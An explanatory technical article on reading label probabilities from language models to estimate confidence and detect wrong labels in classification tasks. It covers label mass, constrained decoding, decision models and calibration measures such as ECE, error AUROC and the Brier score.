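# Detecting language model errors from label probabilities in classification tasks

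## Language models as classifiers, and what a hallucination is in a labelling task

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. Large language models write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Businesses also use them for classification, such as sorting support tickets into queues, detecting spam, or checking whether a document supports a claim. A classifier gives each item one label from a label set, which is a short fixed list such as true and false.

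Witteveen (2026), in *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions*, describes the usual, roundabout method, in which software prompts a model to write an answer and then extracts the label from the text. The written label omits the probabilities that the model has already computed for "true", "false" and every other continuation. These probabilities may help identify wrong labels.

### From a question to a probability

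Suppose the input reads "True or false: Canberra is the capital of Australia. Answer:". The model first splits this text into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may read as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256, according to Amazon's AWS Neuron documentation.

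The model converts the tokens into numbers, runs these through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and it means little alone, since only the gaps between logits matter. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. With invented logits for the Canberra question, the arithmetic looks like this:

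| Next token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.772 | −0.26 |
| False | 2.6 | 13.5 | 0.190 | −1.66 |
| The | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.023 | −3.76 |
| all others together | | 1.0 | 0.014 | |

The last column holds the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. Programmers like log probabilities because the probability of a long text is the product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The difference between two log probabilities also equals the difference between their logits. "True" is 1.4 higher than "False" in both columns, which makes it about four times as probable.

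The program then chooses one token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, this model would write "False" about 19 times in 100. To write a longer answer, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle, but a one-token label needs only one round. If the program chooses "True", the reader sees only that word, whether its probability was 0.77 or 0.9999.

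Confidence is easier to measure in labelling tasks than in free text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that when the answers form a fixed list, the softmax probability of the chosen class serves as the confidence score. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability, and there are too many to add up.

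### Where the scores come from

Pretraining is the first of three training stages that shape the logits. It adjusts the model's internal numbers on a huge body of text so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is usually the negative log probability of that token, so it is 0.26 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.772 and 1.66 when the probability is 0.190.

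Instruction tuning trains a language model further on requests paired with good responses. A model that only continues text might follow one quiz question with another, and this training teaches it to answer the question instead.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. The reward may come from human raters' preferences or from a program that checks the answers.

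Training rewards truth only indirectly. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, whether or not the text is correct. In post-training, which covers all training after that, a human rater can reward an answer that only looks right. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make errors even if the corpus contained none, because some facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

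### False, unsupported or off the list

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it originally meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the supplied text, and notes that the field has no agreed classification scheme.

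An example from Liu and colleagues shows how an output can be a hallucination under one definition but not another. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination relative to the passage but correct about the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore propose first specifying the reference, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a rule for which source prevails in a conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false according to that reference.

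A one-word label can be a hallucination under this definition, because the label and its question together form a claim that can be false. The answer can be as short as one digit. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

A labelling model can therefore be wrong about the world, as when it returns "False" for the Canberra statement, or about a source. Liu and colleagues imagine an article in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and a summary in which the company exceeds expectations. A checker that labels the summary's claim "supported" contradicts the article.

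Claims that the source doesn't mention are harder to label. Suppose the claim is that the company has an office in Singapore, and the article never mentions one. The correct answer to "Does the article support this claim?" is no, even if the office exists. But if the question is only "True or false?", the article doesn't show which label is correct. Liu and colleagues use a third value, "unknown", for such claims and do not automatically count them as hallucinations, but a true/false label set lacks that option.

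An answer outside the label set is a different kind of failure from a wrong label. Witteveen mentions models that drift from the requested format, add commentary or refuse, and Ludwig's *Structured and Constrained LLM Output*, a guide to a machine-learning toolkit, also mentions label names that do not match the list. Such an answer is not necessarily false. For example, "The article doesn't say" may be the most accurate reply available. Software can catch these answers without any knowledge of the subject by comparing them with the list, but this check cannot catch a wrong label that is on the list.

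In a labelling task, a hallucination is a label that is false, or that the given source does not support, and that the model returns as a normal answer. This definition makes "hallucination" nearly a synonym for "classification error", which readers who reserve the word for fabricated detail will find too broad. It also applies only when there is a fact to check the label against. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) had a model score the cities of the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", and Cupertino ranked highest and East Palo Alto lowest. That ranking may well reveal a bias, but there is no reference that could show it to be false.

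### The claim of "zero hallucination"

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Its founder announced that Jev "can't hallucinate" (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Whether that is true depends on how hallucination is defined. Other decision models followed quickly, and by October a community index listed more than 170, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on the use of such models in law.

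The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, explains that TypeSafe's claim of "zero hallucination" means that the output always fits the format the user specified. He adds that TypeSafe concedes the claim is "not empirical". It follows from the design, and no test could refute it. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calls it "close to a definitional guarantee".

Constrained decoding can give ordinary language models the same guarantee. Software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. In the Canberra example, only "True" and "False" would remain, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The restriction doesn't change the logits of the allowed labels, so if the wrong label was ahead before, it is still ahead afterwards. The restriction can even produce a wrong label, because a model that would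 have written "I can't tell" now has to return one of the two.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) independently tested Jev with 346,009 requests across 37 public datasets. On IMDB film reviews, it chose the right one of two labels 96.5 percent of the time, which still leaves nearly 900 wrong labels in 25,000. When it checked claims against source documents, its balanced accuracy was 78.6 percent, and ranged from 59.8 to 90.6 percent across the eleven parts of the collection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Accuracy at sorting short texts by emotion was among the lowest, at 58.5 percent, though the reference labels there come from hashtags, so some of the apparent errors are surely mistakes in the dataset. Accuracy also depended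 heavily on language. In a reading test with four options per question, Jev scored 97.2 percent in English and 37.4 percent in Nigerian Fulfulde.

There is a theoretical reason to expect wrong labels too. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ choices and no option to abstain:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\cdot \text{opt}$$

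"Opt" is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can reach when it separates valid answers from wrong ones by a cut-off on its own probabilities. The factor multiplying opt is 1 with two choices and approaches 2 as the list of choices grows. A shorter list therefore loosens the bound, but does not bring it to zero unless a model of that type can separate valid answers from wrong ones perfectly. The paper's example is a trigram model, which uses only the two preceding words. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them, and it errs at least half the time without inventing anything.

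A fixed list of labels prevents made-up citations, stray commentary and names of products that do not exist. The list can also include a label for inputs that fit none of the others. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev an "out of scope" label alongside 150 kinds of customer request, and it assigned that label to 77.6 percent of the requests that fitted none of the 150. It gave the other 22.4 percent an ordinary label.

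### Two uses of a true-or-false answer

People use label probabilities in two ways. In the first, the model classifies an item, such as a customer's message, and the user wants to know whether the label it chose is right. The probability of that label serves as a score for the model's own answer.

In the second case, a model has already written a text, and a true-or-false question checks whether the source supports a given sentence. Almeida lists such verification among the uses of Jev, and *HAD* (2025) presents models trained to find hallucinations in generated text. Here the hallucination is in the text being checked, but the checker can also make a mistake, either by answering "True" for an unsupported sentence or "False" for a supported one. The probability also has a different meaning here, since 0.03 on "True" is a confident rejection of the sentence.

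Kalai and colleagues formalise the intuition that checking is easier than writing. They show that, leaving aside correction terms, a model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging whether a given answer is valid. But their judging test mixes valid answers with wrong ones drawn at random. A model that checks its own text faces a harder test, because the false sentences it writes are ones to which it already gave a fairly high probability.

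Both uses depend on how reliable the probability is. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that labels to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5 percent of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44 percent of the time. The probability carried information, but a reader who took 0.65 to mean "right about two times in three" would have overestimated the label's accuracy. How likely is a statement to be true when a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6, or 0.99?

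## How to read a confidence score from the label tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and several tokens can stand for the same label, such as "True", "true", and either of them with a space in front. A program has to collect the probabilities of these tokens and put the labels on a common scale before anyone can say that the model is 60 percent confident in "true".

### From token probabilities to a label probability

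The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the label set, and ask for a reply that consists of the label alone.
2. Request the most probable next tokens at the position where the label begins, and convert their log probabilities into probabilities.
3. For each label, add up the probabilities of its spelling variants.
4. Add up these sums over all labels. The total is the label mass, the share of the next-token probability that falls on labels and not on other text.
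5. Divide each label's sum by the label mass. The results are the label probabilities, which add up to 1.

As a formula, the label probability of a label $y$ is

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in V(y)} p(t), \qquad M = \sum_{y' \in L}\;\sum_{t \in V(y')} p(t)$$

where $L$ is the label set, $V(y)$ is the set of tokens that stand for $y$, $p(t)$ is the next-token probability of token $t$, and $M$ is the label mass. Suppose a model returns these probabilities for a true-or-false question:

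| Next token | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.48 | true |
| true | 0.06 | true |
| False | 0.30 | false |
| false | 0.06 | false |
| other text | 0.10 | none |

The probabilities of the two spellings of "true" add up to 0.54 and those of "false" to 0.36, so the label mass is 0.90. The label probability of "true" is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60, although no single token had a probability as high as 0.5. This is also the model's confidence, since "true" is the more probable label. Xie and colleagues, whose experiments are covered in the section on later training, found that dividing by the label mass makes wrong labels easier to detect.

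Researchers handle spelling variants in different ways. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of decision models and ordinary ones, adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", and likewise those of "No" and "no". Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, keep only the most probable variant of each label, which they found worked best. In the example, their rule gives 0.48/0.78, or 0.62. The choice matters more when one label's probability is spread over several spellings. If "True" had 0.40 while "False" and "false" had 0.28 each, a program that picks the most probable token would write "True", although the two spellings of "false" total 0.56.

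In step 2, the label may come later than the first token of the reply. If the reply is a structured record, the first token may be a bracket. If the model reasons in writing first, the label comes after the reasoning, so *System1-Arena* reads the labels of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, only after the reasoning message.

### OpenAI's recipe

In the first example in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), which the company now marks as archived, GPT-4o mini sorts three headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art, and the program requests the two most probable tokens. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, "Art" has a probability of 97.23 percent and "Sports" 1.39 percent. If Technology and Politics have almost no probability, dividing by the sum of these two figures raises "Art" to 98.6 percent.

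The other two headlines, about a smartphone and a mayor's transport plan, get "Technology" and "Politics" at almost exactly 100 percent. For the smartphone headline, the second most likely token is another version of "Technology", which prints identically and probably differs by a space. For the transport headline, it is "Polit", a fragment of "Politics". Because the top two tokens stand for the same label in both cases, the gap between them doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers that label to another.

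The second example gives the model an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asks whether the article contains enough information to answer a question fully. GPT-4o gives "True" a probability of nearly 100 percent for two questions that the article clearly answers. The recipe lists two more questions as only partially covered. GPT-4o returns "False" with 99.14 percent for whether Lovelace collaborated with Charles Dickens, and "True" with 99.59 percent for which concepts she built with Charles Babbage. The second answer is wrong by the recipe's own grouping, yet it has the higher confidence. OpenAI now warns that confidence measures certainty in the classification, "not whether the classification is correct", and tells users to test any threshold on their own task before using it to restrict answers.

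### What a low label mass means

The division in step 5 discards how much of the total probability was on the labels. For the earlier claim about an office in Singapore, which the article never mentions, the model's most probable reply might begin "The article doesn't say", with 0.90 on "The", 0.03 on "True" and 0.02 on "False". The label mass is then 0.05, and the label probability of "true" is 0.03/0.05 = 0.60. This is the same score as in the table above, where nine tenths of the probability was on the labels, even though the model here puts almost all of its probability on a different kind of answer.

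A low label mass can also mean that the reply would open with a pleasantry such as "Sure", that the model would refuse, or that the program's list of label spellings is incomplete. The most probable token usually shows which. A pleasantry calls for a better prompt, and a missing spelling calls for a longer list. A refusal or a reply such as "doesn't say" concerns the item itself, and is a good reason to send the item to a person whatever the label probability.

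Constrained decoding hides this warning because it blocks every token outside the label set. For one-token labels, it gives the same label probabilities as the division, but the reported probabilities add up to 1 for every item, so the Singapore claim looks like an ordinary 60 percent case. A user who wants both numbers can read the unconstrained probabilities first and then do the division. If a service's label probabilities add up to exactly 1 for every item, it probably computed them after blocking the other tokens.

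Training can lower the label mass without visibly changing the label probabilities. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained language models to choose between listed options, using a loss that compares the permitted tokens only with each other. This loss alone does not stop the label mass, which they call "legal mass", from collapsing, so they added a penalty for drift from the original model in either the label mass or the rest of the model's behaviour.

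### Labels missing from the returned list

Commercial services return only the top few tokens, and when a model is very sure, the other label may not be among them. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use language models to label whether a moral value is present (1) or absent (0) in a text. They request the 20 most probable tokens. If both digits appear, they rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, so 0.697 and 0.301 become roughly 0.70 and 0.30. If only the chosen digit appears, they set its probability to 1.0.

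That 1.0 is an upper limit on the true label probability. The missing label can have no more probability than the last token on the list, and no more than the total left over after the listed tokens. With 0.95 on the chosen label and 0.0004 on the twentieth token, the true label probability lies between 0.9996 and 1, so counting the missing label as zero does little harm. With a list of two or five tokens, the range can be much wider. Counting missing labels as zero also gives every item with a missing label the same score, so these items can't be ranked by how doubtful they are. Using the upper limit for the missing label instead of zero preserves some of that ranking. If neither label appears, the score can't be calculated, and the program should report a failure instead of a confidence.

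Chen and colleagues also found that the official interface for DeepSeek-V3 returned a log probability of −9999 for every candidate token, whatever settings they chose. Under their rule, every label would have had a probability of 0 or 1, so they left this model out of the analyses that needed probabilities.

### Labels of several tokens

"True" is normally one token, but a label such as "card delivery estimate" takes several, and the first token alone may not identify it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "very positive" and "very negative", which share their first token. Likewise, the token "Ab" can begin "Abbreviation", "Ability" or "About".

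The direct way to get the probability of a whole label is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Each additional factor is below 1, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities, an effect called label length bias. For example, on a collection of questions from Yahoo, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

Taking the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens) removes the penalty on long labels but introduces a different error. Suppose "Health" has a probability of 0.50, while the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.99. The products are 0.50 and 0.19, so "Health" scores higher. The geometric means are 0.50 and 0.57, so "Business & Finance" scores higher, but only because its second and third tokens are easy to predict from the first.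 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same pattern. When they used the geometric mean, the model chose "Business & Finance" and some other labels too often.

Their correction takes the geometric mean and divides it by the score the same label gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". This removes the advantage of labels that score highly without any input. Averaged over eight datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt, the correction raised Llama's macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5, while the geometric mean alone reached 54.7. Macro-F1 combines missed items and false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels, and has a maximum of 100. The plain product did better than the correction on two datasets with only four or five simple labels.

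### Letters, numbers or one question per label

A common way to avoid the length problem is to label the options A, B, C and so on, and read the probabilities of the letters. Each letter is one token, so one pass through the model gives all the scores. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, use the letters A to P, which limits them to 16 options. However, the model must also connect each letter with its option, and the scores are sensitive to the order of the options, which *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes as a known bias of such scores.

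Numbers allow longer lists than letters, but "1" is also the beginning of "12". Li and Wagle avoid this problem by starting the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and scoring the endings "1]", "2]" up to "12]" and beyond, none of which is the beginning of another. With this method, an unmodified model with 4 billion parameters chose the right one of 77 kinds of banking request 69.0 percent of the time. Geuter and colleagues compared numbers with letters on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and got overall scores of 80.5 out of 100 with numbers and 79.6 with letters. The choice therefore makes little difference with short lists.

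A third format asks a separate true-or-false question about each label. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025) divides each label's probability of "True" by the sum of these probabilities over all labels. If three labels get 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, their shares are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. As with label mass, the undivided probabilities are worth keeping, because values of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the first label a share of 0.60 even though "True" was improbable for all three.

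The evidence is mixed on whether separate questions or multiple choice works better. Pauk and Pacheco tested both on tweets by members of the US Congress. Separate questions scored higher at identifying the moral role of each person or thing mentioned, with a micro-F1 (a 0-to-1 score pooled over all decisions) of 0.444 against 0.348. They also scored higher at first on identifying the moral value a tweet expressed, but multiple choice was slightly better, 0.530 to 0.517, once a program enforced consistency between the answers. On JevBench, a public test for decision models, Li and Wagle's joint method got 81.4 percent right, while a system that judged each option in isolation got 76.2 percent with the same underlying model. They attribute the gap to questions that require comparison, such as which option is the closest match or whether none fits. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in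 Medicine?* (2026) combines the two formats by asking about one candidate at a time but showing all of them in the prompt.

### Items with more than one correct label

A tweet can express joy and surprise at once, but label probabilities from a single softmax have to add up to 1. If joy gets 0.60, surprise can get at most 0.40, however obvious the surprise is.

Letting the model write a list of labels does not remove the problem. Ma and colleagues tracked the probabilities of Llama 3 models as they listed the emotions in tweets, 86 percent of which had at least two correct labels. The larger and more heavily trained models put nearly all the probability on one label at each step, then on a different label at the next. Depending on the model, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one listed in 48 to 69 percent of cases. A low first-step probability therefore doesn't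 show that the model would leave the label out. Ma and colleagues got better results, without extra computation, by scoring each label by the highest probability it reached at any step.

The cleaner alternative is to make a separate two-way choice for each label, so that joy and surprise can both score 0.95. Chen and colleagues fit these choices into one reply, in which the model writes a 1 or 0 after the name of each moral value, and the program applies the division at each digit. This worked better than separate requests. For texts that appeal to authority, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43. However, the digits are not independent, because the probability of each one can depend on the digits already written.

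### When the first token and the written answer disagree

All of these methods assume that the probabilities at the label position reflect the answer the model would give in a full reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open chat models in *My Answer is C*. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders, and checked whether the option with the most probable first token matched the one in the written reply. The two disagreed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in as few as 13.3 percent for the largest (70 billion).

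Refusals explain part of the gap, since a model that declines to give an opinion still has a most probable letter. But the disagreement also appeared on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with known answers. The smallest Llama 2's first-token answer differed from its written answer on 51.4 percent of questions, and its accuracy was 34.9 percent by first token and 41.0 percent by written answer. For the three Mistral models, the two answers differed on 9 to 15 percent of questions, and accuracy was nearly the same by either method. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, but the first-token method still produced letters.

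An example in the prompt could also distort the first token. When Wang and colleagues showed the format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2. It chose C 32 percent of the time when the prompt only asked for a reply that starts with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the questions, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers already agreed.

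*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token misleads. The reply may start with other text, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a token that only looks like a label, as in "A possible answer could be C". Label mass, the total probability on the label tokens, helps detect the first problem because it is low when the reply starts with other text. It doesn't help detect the second, because the article "A" counts as the letter A and keeps the mass high. Labels such as "true" and "false" avoid the second problem.

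Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. Across fourteen tests, this raised the average accuracy of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points and improved calibration. The gains were largest for models that had not followed the format. Gemma 2 rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent on MMLU, though an instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2. Accuracy fell in some cases. For example, an older Gemma model dropped from 77.5 to 64.3 percent on a test of moral decisions.

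Newer models seem to have less of this problem. Li and Wagle used their fixed opening to test Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its token probabilities and its written answers both scored 81.4 percent on JevBench. Over seven other datasets, the token probabilities averaged 78.6 percent and the written answers 78.4 percent. Similar averages could still hide disagreements on individual items, so it is worth comparing the two kinds of answer on a few hundred items before relying on either.

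### Which services return the probabilities

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the user can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so no label is missing and the label mass is exact. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models allow this.

With a hosted model, access to label probabilities depends on the company. OpenAI's recipe uses two settings, one to turn on log probabilities and one to request up to five alternatives per position, and demonstrates them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues requested 20 alternatives from GPT-4o mini. Those models are from an older generation, and the newer ones listed in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, may not accept the same settings. Reasoning is a further complication with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of them. Its documentation page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists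 reasoning efforts from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off, so any label comes after reasoning.

Google offers log probabilities through its cloud service, Vertex AI. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, demonstrates them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. The example request restricts the reply to "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral", which is convenient for classification but brings back the problem of the hidden label mass.

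Many proprietary models don't return token probabilities, as Pauk and Pacheco note. One substitute is to ask the same question many times with random sampling and count the labels, so that 60 "True" replies in 100 give a probability of 0.60. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Both methods did worse in Pauk and Pacheco's test on moral values in tweets, with a micro-F1 of 0.389 for counting and 0.416 for stated confidence, compared with 0.498 for the probability of "True".

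### Decision models

A decision model returns the label probabilities directly. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* dates the announcement of the first one, TypeSafe's Jev, to 15 September 2026. The input consists of a "state", which is a text or a set of named fields such as a customer record, and one or more questions about it. Willison describes three kinds of question. A "Noul" question, short for Bernoulli, returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. A choice question returns a probability for each option. A score question returns a position on a scale whose levels the user describes. Jev evaluates all the questions in a request in parallel, and TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Willison complains that the user gets a number with no account of what in the text produced it.

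TypeSafe has not published the model's weights or training recipe, but it describes a specialised architecture, a parallel sampler and a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, this method rewards probabilities that match actual outcomes, whereas ordinary post-training relies on human preferences.

*Commit or Abstain?* compared Jev with decision models from three other companies on 5,314 questions in which the model had to pick, from five options, the legal rule for which a court had cited a case:

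| Model | Company | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 88.1% | $0.012 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 84.9% | $0.021 |
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | 78.3% | $0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | OpenAI | 72.2% | $0.058 |

GPT-6 Luna, which writes text, got 77.6 percent on the same questions, so a model that returns only probabilities is not necessarily the better classifier. Geuter and colleagues report that Cloudflare made its decision model, Clef, by further training the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. Their group, from Harvard and Microsoft Research, released a family of models called Jeff, which builds on Gemma and Qwen models.

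These open versions show that an ordinary model can give probabilities about as good as a decision model's on these tests, though TypeSafe's architecture may be faster. Geuter and colleagues gave each question to an unmodified Gemma 4 31B as a lettered list, applied the softmax to the letters alone and adjusted the scores with a simple calibration step. On 2,352 questions that they had assembled, the model scored 79.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, compared with 80.1 for Jev. Li and Wagle reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller model, which scored 81.4 percent on JevBench, slightly above the 79.7 percent of a system that others had specially trained from the same base.

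It is less clear how much special training adds. In Li and Wagle's experiments, it raised a very small model from 22.2 to 60.5 percent on the 77 banking requests, while the larger one gained at most a few points on JevBench and lost slightly with one form of training. Geuter and colleagues report that training raised Gemma from 79.6 to 89.0 points. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the program that wrote about a quarter of their test questions also wrote a tenth of the training questions. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a model reason at length, recorded the probabilities it gave the labels at the end, and trained it to give the same probabilities immediately. On 10,938 questions, the trained model was right 79.2 percent of the time, against 78.4 percent for Jev and 73.8 percent for the original model when it wrote its answers without reasoning.

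A decision model's probabilities cover only the permitted answers, so the user cannot see a label mass. The supplier may also adjust the probabilities after the softmax. The software that Geuter and colleagues released with their models moves every yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.60, the user sees 0.801.

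## Whether the scores match how often the model is right

A user who sees 0.80 next to a label will probably take it to mean that about 80 percent of such labels are right. Confidence scores are calibrated when this holds at every level, so that answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right 60 percent of the time and answers with 0.99 are right 99 percent of the time:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

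Calibration describes a large group of answers rather than any single one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, imagine a model that always predicts with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to find the wrong answers because every answer has the same score. Scores can only help find errors if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, regardless of the exact values.

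### ECE, error AUROC and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

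Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. In Islam's test, 44 percent of the Jev labels with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 were right, so the gap is about 0.21. If the bin held a tenth of all answers, it would add 0.021 to the ECE. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points below its diagonal indicate overconfidence.

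Error AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{error AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

In this formula, $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a random correct answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence of a random wrong one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve shows the effect of every possible threshold. The error AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.1 from every confidence would not change it.

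The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every prediction gives 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, so only the true probabilities give the lowest expected score.

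The following table compares three invented models, each of which gets 80 of 100 answers right:

| Confidence | ECE | Error AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 0.182 | 1.00 | 0.181 |
| 1.00 on 50 answers, all right; 0.60 on the other 50, of which 30 are right | 0 | 0.81 | 0.120 |

The model that always gives 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors. The model that gives 0.99 or 0.95 has an average confidence of 0.982 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.182, but a threshold of 0.97 would catch all its errors. This model also has the worst Brier score of the three, so the Brier score alone is not a reliable guide to error detection either.

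ECE can also depend heavily on the bins. With ten equal-width bins, all of the same model's answers fall into the top one. With a hundred, the right and wrong answers would fall into different bins and the ECE would rise to 0.198. ECE figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers binned the answers in the same way.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) also notes that a constant score can have an ECE of zero yet be useless for deciding when to abstain. For a similar reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which studies models including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, reports the Brier score and AUROC along with ECE.

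### The first large test of label probabilities

Much of the current method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Except in one short experiment, the models had only been pretrained.

The first tests were multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They came from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from other tests such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer. Among the BIG-bench tasks, there was no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy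 on a task and its calibration on that task.

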